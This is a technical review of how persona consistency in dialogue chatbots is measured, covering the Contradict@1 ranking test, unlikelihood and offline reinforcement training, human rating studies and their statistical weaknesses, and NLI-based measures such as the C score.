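Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$, where $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the listener. The general form of the loss also has a scaling factor for each token. If the chatbot gives a token in a contradiction a probability of 0.9, the penalty for that token is 2.30. The penalty falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.01 at a probability of 0.01. Training therefore penalises most heavily the parts of a contradiction that the chatbot was most likely to write.

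To test the result, Li and colleagues gave the chatbot a statement and two continuations, one of which contradicted it, and counted the continuation with the lower perplexity as its choice. Guessing would score 50%. In the table, "same conversation" means the two entailing sentences appeared together in a Persona-Chat dialogue, and "same triple only" means they share just an annotated fact.

| Continuation | Chosen over a contradiction, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
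|---|---|---|
| Entailing, same conversation | 72% → 96% | 8.5 → 9.1 |
| Entailing, same triple only | 41% → 85% | 17.5 → 26.6 |
| Neutral | 18% → 78% | 36.7 → 39.4 |
| Contradicting | | 12.5 → 248.9 |

The 18% for neutral continuations is less concerning because a neutral sentence is usually about something else, so it should be less likely than a sentence on the topic, even one that contradicts the speaker. The 41% is more concerning because those continuations express the same fact as the statement and still usually scored lower than the contradictions.

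Li and colleagues think that contradictions ranked so high because they share many words with the statement, and the way Dialogue NLI was made supports this. In 1,000 of its 5,700 contradicting test pairs, one sentence copies the other with a single number changed. In one such pair, the speaker complains about 12 years in real estate, and the contradiction repeats the complaint with fifteen years. Any model that has learned that people repeat phrases will give such copies a high probability. This copy had a perplexity of 3.1, lower than the 3.9 of a correct paraphrase. After the new training, the copy's perplexity rose to 17.6, while the paraphrase's barely changed, at 3.8.

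The chatbot could have learned only that certain sentences tend to be contradictions, whatever comes before them. The running example suggests that it also took the earlier text into account. After training, "I love running" had a perplexity of 226.9 when the speaker disliked running and 3.1 when the speaker liked it. "I despise running" had a perplexity of 9.4 when the speaker disliked running and 247.1 when the speaker liked it. But the training and test pairs both came from Dialogue NLI, so some of the improvement may come from learning the labelling program's mistakes, as with the re-ranking classifier.

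The gains were smaller with whole Persona-Chat dialogues than with single statements. The perplexity of contradictions less than doubled, from 35.9 to 63.5, whereas it rose twentyfold in the simpler task. The chatbot preferred neutral replies to contradictions 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%. This set-up is closer to the 31-candidate test, though each choice is still between two replies. Li and colleagues don't report Contradict@1, and it can't be calculated from their pairwise figures, because a chatbot fails a test question if even one of the ten contradictions is likely enough to rank first.

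The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary conversation. Its perplexity on ConvAI2's human replies rose from 11.4 to 11.9 with training on single statements, and to 11.8 with training on dialogues.

Shea and Yu make two criticisms of unlikelihood training. It treats neutral and entailing replies as equally good, so it doesn't encourage a chatbot to express its persona. It also penalises every token of a contradiction, including harmless ones like "I" and "have", which they say can make replies incoherent. The single-statement results show some sign of this damage, as agreeing sentences with the same triple also became less likely (17.5 to 26.6). In whole dialogues the same kind of reply became slightly more likely, so the damage isn't inevitable.

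*BoB* (2021) measures the perplexity gap directly by subtracting the average perplexity of entailed replies from that of contradicted ones. The gap for its own model is 83.4 − 7.3 = 76.1. A large gap is a good sign, but a few contradictions with very high perplexities can produce one on their own. Contradict@1 depends on the most likely contradiction in each list, which an average can hide.

Shea and Yu proposed a third remedy, offline reinforcement learning, and tested it on the 31 candidates. They matched Dialogue NLI pairs to Persona-Chat conversations to get about 42,000 replies, each with a reward of +1 if it agrees with the persona and −1 if it contradicts it. Training makes agreeing replies more likely and contradictions less likely. They tried two ways of weighting the examples. GOLD weights every token by the probability that the chatbot currently gives it. Their own method, VaRMI,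 does this only for contradictions and gives agreeing replies full weight.

| Version of BlenderBot 3 | Hits@1 | Entail@1 | Random | Contradict@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 26.6 | 29.5 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 30.4 | 10.9 | 31.2 |
| GOLD | 37.5 | 37.3 | 5.4 | 19.9 |
| VaRMI | 37.6 | 37.6 | 4.4 | 20.3 |

The second row shows an older method that rewards the chatbot for replies it writes during training, which made no significant difference. In the first row, the unmodified three-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 chose contradicting and entailing replies almost equally often, whereas the 2019 and 2020 chatbots preferred contradictions.

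The two new methods reached nearly the same Contradict@1 in different ways. GOLD made both agreeing and contradicting replies less likely, especially contradicting ones. VaRMI made agreeing replies more likely and nearly doubled the loss on contradicting ones.

### Large language models on this test

Nobody seems to have published 31-candidate scores for a large language model in 2025 or 2026. BlenderBot 3, tested in 2023, is the most recent chatbot with known results. Published Hits@1, Entail@1 and Contradict@1 scores therefore don't show how consistent current systems are.

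Researchers still use the data but measure other things. Lee and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen2, Mistral and LLaMA 3. For these models, they report word overlap with the gold reply and the C score, which uses a classifier to judge what the model writes. They give Hits@1 only for smaller models, on the ConvAI2 lists. *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) also uses the C score. *Score Before You Speak* (2025) includes large language models and has people rate consistency from 1 to 3. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has another language model decide whether each reply is consistent.

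The test needs a perplexity for 542 × 31 = 16,802 short messages, which takes little computation with a model whose weights anyone can download, so the amount of computation can't explain the gap. Running the test again without the persona would double the computation and show how much of the score comes from word frequency.

That second run would be worth doing even for a very capable model. A larger model should make better use of the persona, but surface form competition doesn't disappear with size. On OpenBookQA, Holtzman and colleagues' correction added 25.6 points for a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters and 24.8 points for one with 175 billion. A current model might also assign low likelihood to all 31 candidates because of their style, which is that of lower-case messages by crowdworkers with a space before each comma.

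Closed models are harder to test because the provider would have to return the probability of each token in a text that the tester supplies. Probabilities for the model's own output aren't enough, because the model will almost never write one of the 31 candidates word for word. Without the candidates' token probabilities, a tester can only show the model the candidates and ask it to choose.

Ou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *DialogBench*, used both procedures in a test with 12 kinds of dialogue task. For models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), they took the option with the lowest perplexity. They showed the instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4, all the options together and asked for the label of the right one. In the task of choosing a reply that suits a given personality, the results were:

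| Model | Procedure | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 13 models without instruction tuning, average | Lowest perplexity | 20.4% |
| 13 instruction-tuned models, average | Asked to choose | 44.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Lowest perplexity | 19.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Asked to choose | 47.5% |
| GPT-4 | Asked to choose | 76.8% |
| People | Asked to choose | 90.0% |

The two Mistral models are closely related, so size alone doesn't explain the gap between them. But both the training and the procedure changed, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. GPT-4's score may also be inflated, because GPT-4 wrote the questions and then removed those it judged to be wrong.

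Asking a model to choose a reply also measures a different ability from ranking replies by perplexity. The prompt contains both "I have a dog" and "I don't have a dog", so the model can check each against the persona before it answers, whereas perplexity ranking scores each candidate separately. A model could be very good at spotting the contradiction in a list and still contradict its persona when it writes. Scores from the two procedures therefore shouldn't go in the same table column, even if both are called Contradict@1.

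The order of the options also affects which one a model picks. Ou and colleagues found that several models tended to pick options in certain positions in the list, so they placed the right answers at random. With 31 options, a tester would do better to present each list several times in different orders and check whether the choice stays the same.

Finally, the Persona-Chat conversations have been public since 2018, so a current model may have been trained on the gold replies. Ou and colleagues had GPT-4 write new dialogues for this reason. A model that has memorised the conversations could rank the gold reply first without using the persona, which would raise Hits@1 and probably lower Contradict@1. The run without the persona would show part of this effect, because a memorised reply should stay likely when the persona is removed.

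## Whether people notice when the scores improve

In three studies, researchers lowered a chatbot's Contradict@1 score and then had people rate its replies. People rated the improved chatbots as more consistent each time, but by less than you would expect from the scores, and several of the gains could be due to chance. One of the chatbots with the best scores also got the lowest ratings for conversation quality.

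### A hundred conversations with each version

Welleck and colleagues collected 100 conversations between crowdworkers and the memory network with re-ranking, and another 100 without it. In each conversation, the worker and the network each played a random persona for at least five or six turns. Afterwards the worker saw the network's persona and rated from 1 to 5 how well the network had represented it. The worker also marked each reply that was consistent with the persona, and each that contradicted the persona or an earlier reply.

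Some workers are stricter than others, so Welleck and colleagues also calculated calibrated scores. For the ratings from 1 to 5, they assumed that the score $S_{ij}$ that worker $j$ gives to version $i$ follows a normal distribution:

$$S_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(M_i + A_j,\ 1)$$

Here $M_i$ is the quality of the version and $A_j$ is the generosity of the worker. A worker could rate up to ten conversations with each version. If a worker gives everything low scores, the estimate of $A_j$ falls, so the low scores distort the estimates of $M_i$ less. Calibration of the marks is similar, but adds a term for the turn because chatbots may get worse as a conversation goes on.

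| Measure | Raw, without → with re-ranking | Calibrated, without → with re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (1 to 5) | 2.11 → 2.34 | 2.21 → 2.38 |
| Replies marked consistent | 24% → 28% | 27% → 35% |
| Replies marked contradictory | 23% → 19% | 25% → 16% |

The share of replies that people marked as contradictory fell by more than a third in the calibrated data and by about a sixth in the raw data. The raw figure is close to the 19% reduction that people found when Nie and colleagues tested a different re-ranker. Contradict@1 fell much more, by 72% on the Haves set and 77% on the Likes set. Part of the gap arose because the workers also marked contradictions of earlier replies, which the re-ranker didn't check for.

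The evidence for any improvement is also weaker than the calibrated figures suggest. A hundred conversations of this length contain roughly 550 replies by the network. Even if those replies were independent, the raw 4-point drop in contradictions would be only 1.6 standard errors. The raw rise in the overall score is 1.4 standard errors. Calibration more than doubled the drop in contradictions, presumably because the re-ranked network happened to be rated by stricter workers. The correction is reasonable, but it means that over half of the reported drop depends on the statistical model. The calibrated rates also have standard deviations of 8 and 6 points.

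All three measures did move in the right direction. They come from the same conversations, though, so they aren't three separate confirmations.

### Single replies read by three judges

Kim and colleagues had people judge individual replies instead of chatting with the model. They sampled 250 test examples and showed three crowdworkers the persona, the conversation so far and the reply that TransferTransfo wrote, with or without the imaginary listener. Each crowdworker scored the reply +1 if it was consistent with the persona, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it contradicted it, and also rated how engaging the reply was on a 4-point scale.

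The average for consistency rose from 0.53 to 0.61, or from 0.44 to 0.52 after calibration. Each raw average has a standard error of 0.02, so the difference is almost three times its own standard error, which makes this the clearest improvement of the first two studies. If the published errors treat three judgements of the same reply as independent, the true errors are somewhat larger. The calibrated average for engagement hardly changed, going from 2.48 to 2.52. Kim and colleagues point out that a chatbot could easily become more consistent by writing boring replies, and the engagement ratings suggest that theirs didn't do this.

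The gain of 0.08 is hard to compare with the fall in Contradict@1 from 46.5% to 19.7%, because the listener had a much weaker setting when the chatbot wrote its own replies. The gain is also an average, so for every 100 replies it could mean that eight neutral replies became consistent or that four contradictory ones did. The published figures don't separate these cases.

The judges' scale also gives more credit for mentioning the persona than for leaving it out. In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot's persona has worked at the same company for 15 years, and the partner says they are a recovering alcoholic. The unmodified chatbot says it is sorry to hear that, then claims to be a retired professional athlete. With the listener, the chatbot replies "i work in a company and i'm a workaholic". This is tactless but fits the persona, so it should earn +1 for consistency. The human speaker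 congratulated the partner on trying to recover, which would earn 0.

### Two chatbots with nearly the same scores

Shea and Yu provide the most informative comparison, because two of their chatbots did almost equally well on the 31-candidate test but not with people. These are the GOLD and VaRMI versions of BlenderBot 3, which differ in how offline reinforcement learning weights the examples. "Offline" means that the chatbot learns from replies that people have already written, so it doesn't have to write new ones during training. For each token $u_t$ of a reply, training changes the chatbot's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

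$$w_t\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(u_t)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the token more likely, $R$ is the reward of +1 or −1, and $w_t$ is the weight. In ordinary training on human replies, $R$ and $w_t$ are always 1.

The weight is a correction, needed because the formula is meant for replies written by the chatbot, but people wrote these. Ideally, the weight would be the chatbot's probability for the token divided by the probability that a person would have written it. The second probability is unknown, so GOLD, an existing algorithm unrelated to gold replies, treats it as the same for every example. That leaves the chatbot's probability as the weight. In an agreeing reply, a token with a probability of 0.5 then gets 50 times the weight of a token with a probability of 0.01.

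VaRMI differs from GOLD only in giving every token in an agreeing reply a weight of 1. The reasoning is that ordinary training has already brought the chatbot's probabilities for good replies close to people's, so the ratio between them should be about 1. This makes training less erratic. In the paper's data, the weights varied about half as much, relative to their average, as they did with GOLD.

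For the human test, Shea and Yu recruited 90 people, mostly college students, by email, on social media and in person. They avoided Amazon Mechanical Turk because they had found many of its workers disengaged. Each person chatted for at least seven turns with one of three chatbots, chosen at random, and each chatbot had 30 raters. People saw the chatbot's persona only after the chat. They then rated the quality of the conversation and how well the chatbot had represented its persona, both from 1 to 5. The table gives Contradict@1 in percent and the average ratings, with the standard deviation of the raw ratings in brackets.

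| Version of BlenderBot 3 | Contradict@1 | Consistency, raw | Consistency, calibrated | Quality, raw | Quality, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 30.6 | 3.67 (1.32) | 3.66 | 3.20 (1.03) | 3.18 |
| GOLD | 19.9 | 4.30 (0.84) | 4.23 | 2.77 (1.17) | 2.72 |
| VaRMI | 20.3 | 3.97 (1.01) | 3.99 | 3.33 (0.99) | 3.35 |

The GOLD chatbot got the highest ratings for consistency and the lowest for quality. Several people complained that it ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead, and some felt the conversation was almost scripted. In one chat, it played a devout Catholic nurse whose favourite food is pizza. When the person asked how often it went to confession, it answered "Every time i eat pizza", and it kept returning to pizza. In another, it played a vet who lives in Florida and loves drama books. When the person asked what there is to do in Florida,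 it replied that there are a lot of drama books to read.

Such replies don't contradict the persona, so they do no harm to a consistency rating.

The VaRMI chatbot sometimes did this too. One person proposed a "work out party" to a VaRMI chatbot whose persona loves ice cream, and it repeatedly brought up ice cream. When the person told it to forget about ice cream and help choose a colour to wear, the chatbot asked what colour the ice cream was. The unmodified chatbot had the opposite problem, and was the only one to receive several complaints that it didn't represent its persona. In one chat it claimed to be a professional musician, then said it had never learned to play an instrument because its parents were police officers.

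It is unclear why GOLD had the worse effect. GOLD may mainly reinforce what the chatbot is already likely to write. If the chatbot already tends to use a few stock sentences about its persona, GOLD would give them most of the weight and give very little to less predictable ways of agreeing. This would fit the finding that GOLD made human-written agreeing replies less likely overall, whereas VaRMI made them more likely.

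### How much thirty raters can show

With 30 people per chatbot, the only statistically significant difference from the unmodified version in the raw ratings is GOLD's gain in consistency (p-value about 0.03). GOLD's loss of quality has a p-value of 0.14. VaRMI's gain of 0.13 in quality has a p-value of about 0.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

Shea and Yu nevertheless report that VaRMI significantly improved quality after calibration. This looks like a statistical error. Each person rated a single conversation, so calibration can't separate the rater's generosity from the chatbot's quality. It barely changed the averages, but the standard deviations fell from about 1 to about 0.26. The calibration model gives each rating a variance of 1 for the rater's generosity and another 1 for chance. With 30 raters, the uncertainty of the average should then be $\sqrt{2/30}=0.26$, almost exactly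 what they report.

The calibrated figures therefore seem to measure the uncertainty of each average, no longer the spread among raters. Using them as the spread in a t-test would divide by $\sqrt{30}$ a second time and make VaRMI's calibrated gain of 0.17 look significant, although the gain is less than half its standard error.

The evidence for a difference between GOLD and VaRMI is stronger. The gap of 0.56 in raw quality has a p-value of about 0.05, and the complaints also favor VaRMI. So there is fair evidence that people preferred talking to the VaRMI chatbot over the GOLD one, but not that they preferred it to the original.

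Studies of this kind are usually too small to detect the effects they look for. Zhang and colleagues found in 2018 that people's ratings varied so much that they obscured the differences between their models. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the true difference between two chatbots is 0.3, a study needs about 175 raters per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The ranking test has an advantage here because a program can score 542 dialogues at almost no cost.

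### What the ranking test rewards

Replies that stated a true but irrelevant persona fact, such as one about pizza in a conversation about confession, annoyed people. Such replies get onto the 31-candidate lists only by accident, which is partly why GOLD and VaRMI scored nearly the same on that test.

The choice of turns also matters because every gold reply states a persona fact. A neutral reply therefore always counts as a miss under Hits@1 and Entail@1, but not as an error under Contradict@1, so only the first two scores reward mentioning the persona.

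In real conversation, most replies have nothing to do with most persona facts. Lee and colleagues ran an NLI classifier on pairs of persona sentences and human replies from the ConvAI2 training data. It labelled 84.1% of the pairs as neutral, 14.1% as entailment and 1.8% as contradiction. In Dialogue NLI, each label makes up about a third of the pairs.

The 84% is a share of pairs, and each reply is paired with every sentence of the persona, so it isn't the share of replies that ignore the persona. The counts average 4.5 persona sentences and 0.63 entailments per reply. At most 63% of replies can therefore express a persona fact, and fewer do if some replies entail more than one sentence. That leaves at least 37% that express none. Song and colleagues counted by reply, also with a classifier, and found that 48% of human replies in Persona-Chat entail the persona and 1.16% contradict it, which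 leaves about half neutral.

(The figures for contradiction are particularly uncertain. If the classifier mislabelled only 2% of the neutral pairs as contradictions, that would account for nearly all of the ones that Lee and colleagues found.)

So the test covers a kind of turn that makes up perhaps half of Persona-Chat and probably much less of ordinary conversation. The Persona-Chat workers were told to play their characters and get to know each other, which encouraged them to list facts about themselves. People discussing a film or planning a trip would have less reason to mention their jobs or pets.

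Having so many neutral replies also makes it hard for human judges to compare chatbots. Song and colleagues had people label a sample of replies. Most were neutral, and the comparison of consistency gave no significant result. A judge who reads 100 replies may see only a few that could count for or against a chatbot.

A fairer ranking test would include turns where the human speaker said nothing about the persona, and would count a neutral reply as correct on those turns. It would also include true but irrelevant persona facts among the wrong answers. VaRMI and GOLD might then get different scores.

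### Overuse of the persona in large language models

Large language models, like the GOLD chatbot, often bring in persona facts that depart from the flow of the conversation, which makes their replies unnatural. Kim, Koo and Lim (2024) call this the "overuse problem" in *PANDA*.

Shin, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, tested whether models leave out persona facts that don't fit the conversation. They gave four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, the same Persona-Chat conversations with different amounts of the persona. One part of the experiment used only turns where the partner's last message was unrelated to any persona sentence, so the best reply would usually leave the persona out. The table shows averages over the four models. The overuse score rises when a reply uses off-topic persona facts or too many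 persona facts. The C score adds a point for each persona sentence that a classifier labels as entailed and subtracts one for each it labels as contradicted.

| Persona given to the model | Overuse (lower is better) | C score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.598 | 0.112 |
| One irrelevant sentence | 0.822 | 0.517 |
| The whole persona | 0.898 | 0.919 |

When the models received a larger number of irrelevant facts, they used more of them, and this raised their C scores. Entail@1 has the same bias in principle.

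Shin and colleagues also asked people to rate how appropriately 500 replies used the persona, with one rating per reply. The C score had no detectable correlation with these ratings (0.03). In a second round, three crowdworkers rated each of 100 replies, and the correlation was −0.05. The workers agreed with each other only slightly. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.155. Even with ratings this noisy, a perfect measure could reach a correlation of roughly 0.6 with the average of three ratings, so noise alone doesn't explain the result. Shin and colleagues propose a replacement measure that compares the topics of the reply with those of the partner's message, but its correlations with the ratings in the two rounds were only 0.09 and 0.16.

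People did notice when overuse of the persona decreased. Shin and colleagues measured how a model's internal activations differed when the prompt contained the whole persona rather than only the relevant sentences, then subtracted a multiple of that difference while the model was writing. Annotators compared 50 pairs of replies on Persona-Chat and judged that the modified model's reply used the persona more appropriately in 76% of pairs and was more coherent in 68%. The sample is small, but the preference is clearer than any that the consistency methods produced for conversation quality.

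Another approach is to score a chatbot by how closely it matches people, so that both too much and too little persona count against it. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *EVAL4SIM*, have a search program read a persona and look for the matching conversation among many others. If the program finds a chatbot's conversations less easily than human ones, the chatbot has revealed too little of its persona. If it finds them more easily, the chatbot has probably been too blunt. With $a_i$ for the program's success on human conversations, $b_i$ for its success on the chatbot's, and $w_i$ as weights for the different numbers of conversations searched, the score is

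$$\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i b_i}{\max\left(\sum_i w_i a_i^2,\ \sum_i w_i b_i^2\right)}$$

A chatbot whose values are all 20% below the human ones gets 0.8, and so does one whose values are all 25% above them.

By this measure, several current models come close to people. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.983. This score and the overuse that Shin and colleagues found can both be true, because the search program uses one speaker's side of a whole conversation and doesn't measure whether each fact came up at a sensible moment. The generated conversations were also about twice as long as the human ones (Gemma 3 12B's had 32 messages, compared with 16), which leaves more room to spread the facts out. A model could reveal its persona about as clearly as a person does overall and still mention facts at the wrong time. In one of Shin and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1 brought up its tattoos when asked about knitting.

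### Why Contradict@1 is not an error rate

A Contradict@1 of 20% doesn't mean that a chatbot contradicts its persona in a fifth of its replies in conversation. Every test item is about a fact that invites a contradiction, and Welleck and colleagues put ten replies that contradict the persona among the 31 candidates, which doesn't happen in conversation.

The planted candidates can have a large effect. Suppose a chatbot is half as likely to choose any particular contradicting candidate as any particular non-contradicting one. With ten contradictions among the 31 candidates, it chooses one of them 5/(5+21) of the time, or 19%. With only one contradiction on the list, the rate would be 0.5/(0.5+30), or 1.6%, even though the chatbot is equally good at avoiding contradictions in both cases.

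Without re-ranking, the memory network's Contradict@1 was close to the rate at which people noticed contradictions, but this was a coincidence. Its Contradict@1 was 22.6%, pooled over the three evaluation sets using the smallest set sizes that fit the published percentages, and the workers who chatted with it marked 23% of its replies as contradictory. With re-ranking, the pooled Contradict@1 fell to 6.4%, while the workers still marked 19% of replies, or 16% after calibration.

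The two numbers need not match, because the workers counted contradictions of earlier replies as well as of the persona, and they judged every turn, including those where no persona fact was relevant. They also decided for themselves what counted as a contradiction, whereas the test uses labels from a program.

The connection between Contradict@1 and the contradictions a user sees is even weaker for a chatbot that writes its own replies. How often such a chatbot contradicts itself depends on the total probability it gives to all possible contradictory replies, and on what its partner asks. The test measures only whether one of ten particular contradictory sentences ranks first. Contradict@1 can show that one chatbot ranks those sentences first less often than another, but halving the score may not halve the number of contradictions a user sees.

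A user also cares about the whole conversation, and the chance of a contradiction grows with each reply. If 19% of replies contain a contradiction and the errors are independent, only 28% of six-reply chats are free of them. At 2% per reply, 89% of six-reply chats would have none, but a 50-reply chat would still have a 64% chance of containing at least one.

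## Scoring freely written replies: the C score and entailment rates

To measure how consistent a chatbot's freely written replies are with its persona, researchers run an NLI classifier on each reply paired with each persona sentence. The result depends on which classifier they use and how they combine its labels.

### Combining the labels

The most common measure is the C score. Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning*, defined it for a reply $u$ and persona sentences $p_1,\dots,p_m$ as

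$$C(u) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j$$

where $s_j$ is +1 if the classifier finds that the reply entails sentence $p_j$, −1 if it finds a contradiction, and 0 if it finds neither.

A chatbot's C score is the average over its replies. With a persona of five sentences, it can range from −5 to 5.

Song and colleagues instead give each reply a single label. A reply is entailing if it entails any persona sentence. Otherwise it is contradicting if it contradicts any, and neutral if it does neither. They then report the percentage of replies with each label.

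Suppose the persona is "i have a dog", "i work as a nurse", "i love country music" and "i am tall", and the classifier makes no mistakes:

| Reply | Entails | Contradicts | C score | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "how are you?" | | | 0 | Neutral |
| "i'm a nurse" | nurse | | 1 | Entailing |
| "i'm a lawyer" | | nurse | −1 | Contradicting |
| "my dog misses me when i'm at my law firm" | dog | nurse | 0 | Entailing |
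| "i'm a nurse, i have a dog and i love country music" | nurse, dog, music | | 3 | Entailing |

The reply about the law firm gets a C score of 0, the same as "how are you?", because the correct detail about the dog offsets the wrong job. The single-label rule is more lenient and counts the reply as entailing.

The last reply scores 3 whatever the partner asked. If the partner asked "what do you do for work?", "i'm a nurse" would be a more natural answer, but it scores only 1. The single-label rule at least gives no extra credit for the second and third facts.

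Large language models get higher C scores in this way even when the partner's message is related to part of the persona. On such turns, the four models that Shin and colleagues tested averaged a C score of 0.622 with only the related persona sentences and 0.868 with the whole persona.

A reply can also get a high score despite containing a contradiction. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, give the example of a reply with the labels 1, 1, 1, −1 and 0, which scores 2. A reply with one entailment and no contradiction scores only 1.

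Counting entailments and contradictions separately avoids the cancellation. In the table, three of the five replies entail something, two contradict something, and the law-firm reply does both. The average C score of 0.6 doesn't show the contradictions, and the single-label rule counts only one of them.

### Human replies beside those of chatbots

Lin and Madotto's group wanted a chatbot to learn a character's persona from a few of that character's earlier conversations, without reading the persona sentences. They used meta-learning, which here means training a model to adapt well to a character after a little further training on that character's conversations. Crowdworkers rated 300 replies as consistent (1), neutral (0) or contradictory (−1).

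| Who wrote the replies | C score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.33 | 0.234 |
| Chatbot with meta-learning | 0.20 | 0.197 |
| Chatbot that reads the persona sentences | 0.07 | 0.011 |
| Chatbot with ordinary training on the same conversations | 0.00 | 0.038 |

Lin and colleagues take the agreement between the two columns as confirmation that the C score is meaningful. Four rows are modest evidence, and the two columns rank the bottom two in opposite order, though the gap in their human ratings is small enough to be due to chance. But the large gain from meta-learning appears in both columns, and the classifier was not used to train these chatbots, so they could not have learned its mistakes.

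Human replies also came out well ahead in the percentages that Song and colleagues report:

| Who wrote the replies | Entailing | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.0% | 1.2% |
| Song and colleagues' chatbot | 19.1% | 5.6% |
| Transformer that reads the persona | 14.2% | 9.0% |
| Network that does not see the persona | 8.4% | 12.9% |

The 1.2% figure probably understates how often the classifier found contradictions in human replies, because a reply that contradicts one persona sentence but entails another counts as entailing. Lee and colleagues counted every pair of a human reply and a persona sentence, and their classifier found about 8 contradictions per 100 replies. They used a different classifier and different conversations, so it is unknown how much of the difference between the two figures comes from the counting rule.

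### What separate counts reveal

*Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of measure. The researchers used a program to extract persona facts from Reddit comments, then trained a chatbot called PPDS to write the comments from those facts. Because each fact came from the comment the chatbot had to write, the chatbot could learn that every persona fact belongs in the reply. To counter this, the researchers added unrelated facts that the chatbot had to ignore.

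In the table, the C score is multiplied by 100, and the human rating again runs from −1 to 1. DialoGPT is an older chatbot that was also trained on Reddit data.

| Chatbot | Entailing | Contradicting | C score × 100 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, trained further on Persona-Chat | 31.0% | 7.0% | 30.2 | 0.16 |
| PPDS without the unrelated facts | 33.8% | 7.4% | 41.6 | 0.14 |
| PPDS | 42.7% | 5.8% | 49.5 | 0.42 |
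| PPDS, trained further on Persona-Chat | 39.1% | 4.1% | 44.3 | 0.44 |

The second chatbot's C score is 11.4 points above the first's, but it contradicts its persona slightly more often and people rated it no higher. Most of that lead comes from replies that match several persona sentences. If every reply had at most one label other than neutral, the C score would equal the percentage of entailing replies minus the percentage of contradicting replies. The second chatbot would then lead by 2.4 points, with 26.4 against 24.0.

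The last two rows show the opposite case. Further training on Persona-Chat lowered the C score by 5.2 points, but cut the share of contradicting replies by almost a third, and human ratings of coherence rose from 1.54 to 1.80 out of 2. Choosing between the two versions by C score would therefore favor the one that contradicts itself more and was rated less coherent.

Jun and Lee found a similar conflict in conversations written by large language models. They sorted Persona-Chat sentences by sentiment and built personas that were entirely positive or entirely negative. Each model then wrote both sides of about 3,000 conversations per condition. They report the C score and a contradiction ratio, which is the number of contradictions divided by the total number of contradictions and entailments.

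We can estimate the underlying counts from these two figures. If $r$ is the contradiction ratio, the number of non-neutral labels per reply is $C/(1-2r)$, and a share $r$ of those labels are contradictions. The last two columns use this estimate, so they are approximate.

| Model | Persona | C score | Contradiction ratio | Entailments per 100 replies | Contradictions per 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
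| Ministral 8B | Negative | 0.778 | 9.9% | 87 | 10 |
| | Positive | 0.595 | 5.8% | 63 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Negative | 0.520 | 13.5% | 62 | 10 |
| | Positive | 0.452 | 8.8% | 50 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Negative | 0.444 | 14.7% | 54 | 9 |
| | Positive | 0.428 | 9.8% | 48 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Negative | 0.423 | 13.6% | 50 | 8 |
| | Positive | 0.465 | 7.6% | 51 | 4 |

All four models contradicted negative personas about twice as often as positive ones. Yet three of them have a higher C score with negative personas, because they also mentioned those personas more often.

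The contradiction ratio also has a weakness, because it falls when a reply includes more correct persona facts, even if the contradiction remains. A reply with one entailment and one contradiction has a ratio of 50%, but adding two more entailments lowers it to 25%. The number of contradictions per 100 replies doesn't have this problem.

Longer replies also have more room for persona facts, which can raise the C score. In another of Jun and Lee's experiments, Llama 3.2 3B either wrote a whole conversation at once or wrote each turn separately with only that speaker's persona. The second method raised the C score from 0.371 to 0.609, but it also lengthened the average reply from about 22 words to 58. The estimated number of contradictions fell from 8 to 6 per 100 replies, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

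Separate counts lose their value if researchers merge them again. Bao and colleagues measure the share of pairs that a classifier labels as contradictions with a confidence of at least 0.7, which leaves out doubtful cases. They then combine this rate with two others into a naturalness score:

$$0.565 \times \text{coherence} + 0.126 \times (1-\text{persona contradictions}) + 0.309 \times (1-\text{self-contradictions})$$

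The weights reflect how much each component varies between human conversations. People rarely contradict their personas, so the rate of persona contradictions varies little and gets the smallest weight. If a chatbot's rate rose from 1% to 11% of pairs, its naturalness score would fall by only 0.013.

### Training for agreement with the persona

*Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* presents a training method called PAL. The model first learns to pick the persona sentence that suits the conversation and to write replies. It then learns to prefer the human reply over one it wrote without seeing the persona. After training, it picks a persona sentence before writing a reply.

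Two annotators rated persona consistency from 1 to 3 on 100 samples. The table shows some of the 27 systems:

| System | C score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with PAL | 0.909 | 2.82 |
| GPT-3.5 with two example conversations | 0.884 | 2.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with prompt tuning | 0.642 | 2.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 2.28 |
| GPT-2 with SimOAP | 0.170 | 2.15 |

PAL comes first on both measures, which is good evidence that it helps Llama. The C score is a poorer guide for other comparisons. GPT-3.5's C score is well above the prompt-tuned Llama's, but the annotators clearly preferred the Llama model. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.54 over all 27 systems, where 1 means the same order. It is about 0.92 for the nine systems that Hong and colleagues tested. Those were mostly versions of one chatbot, which may make them easier to rank.

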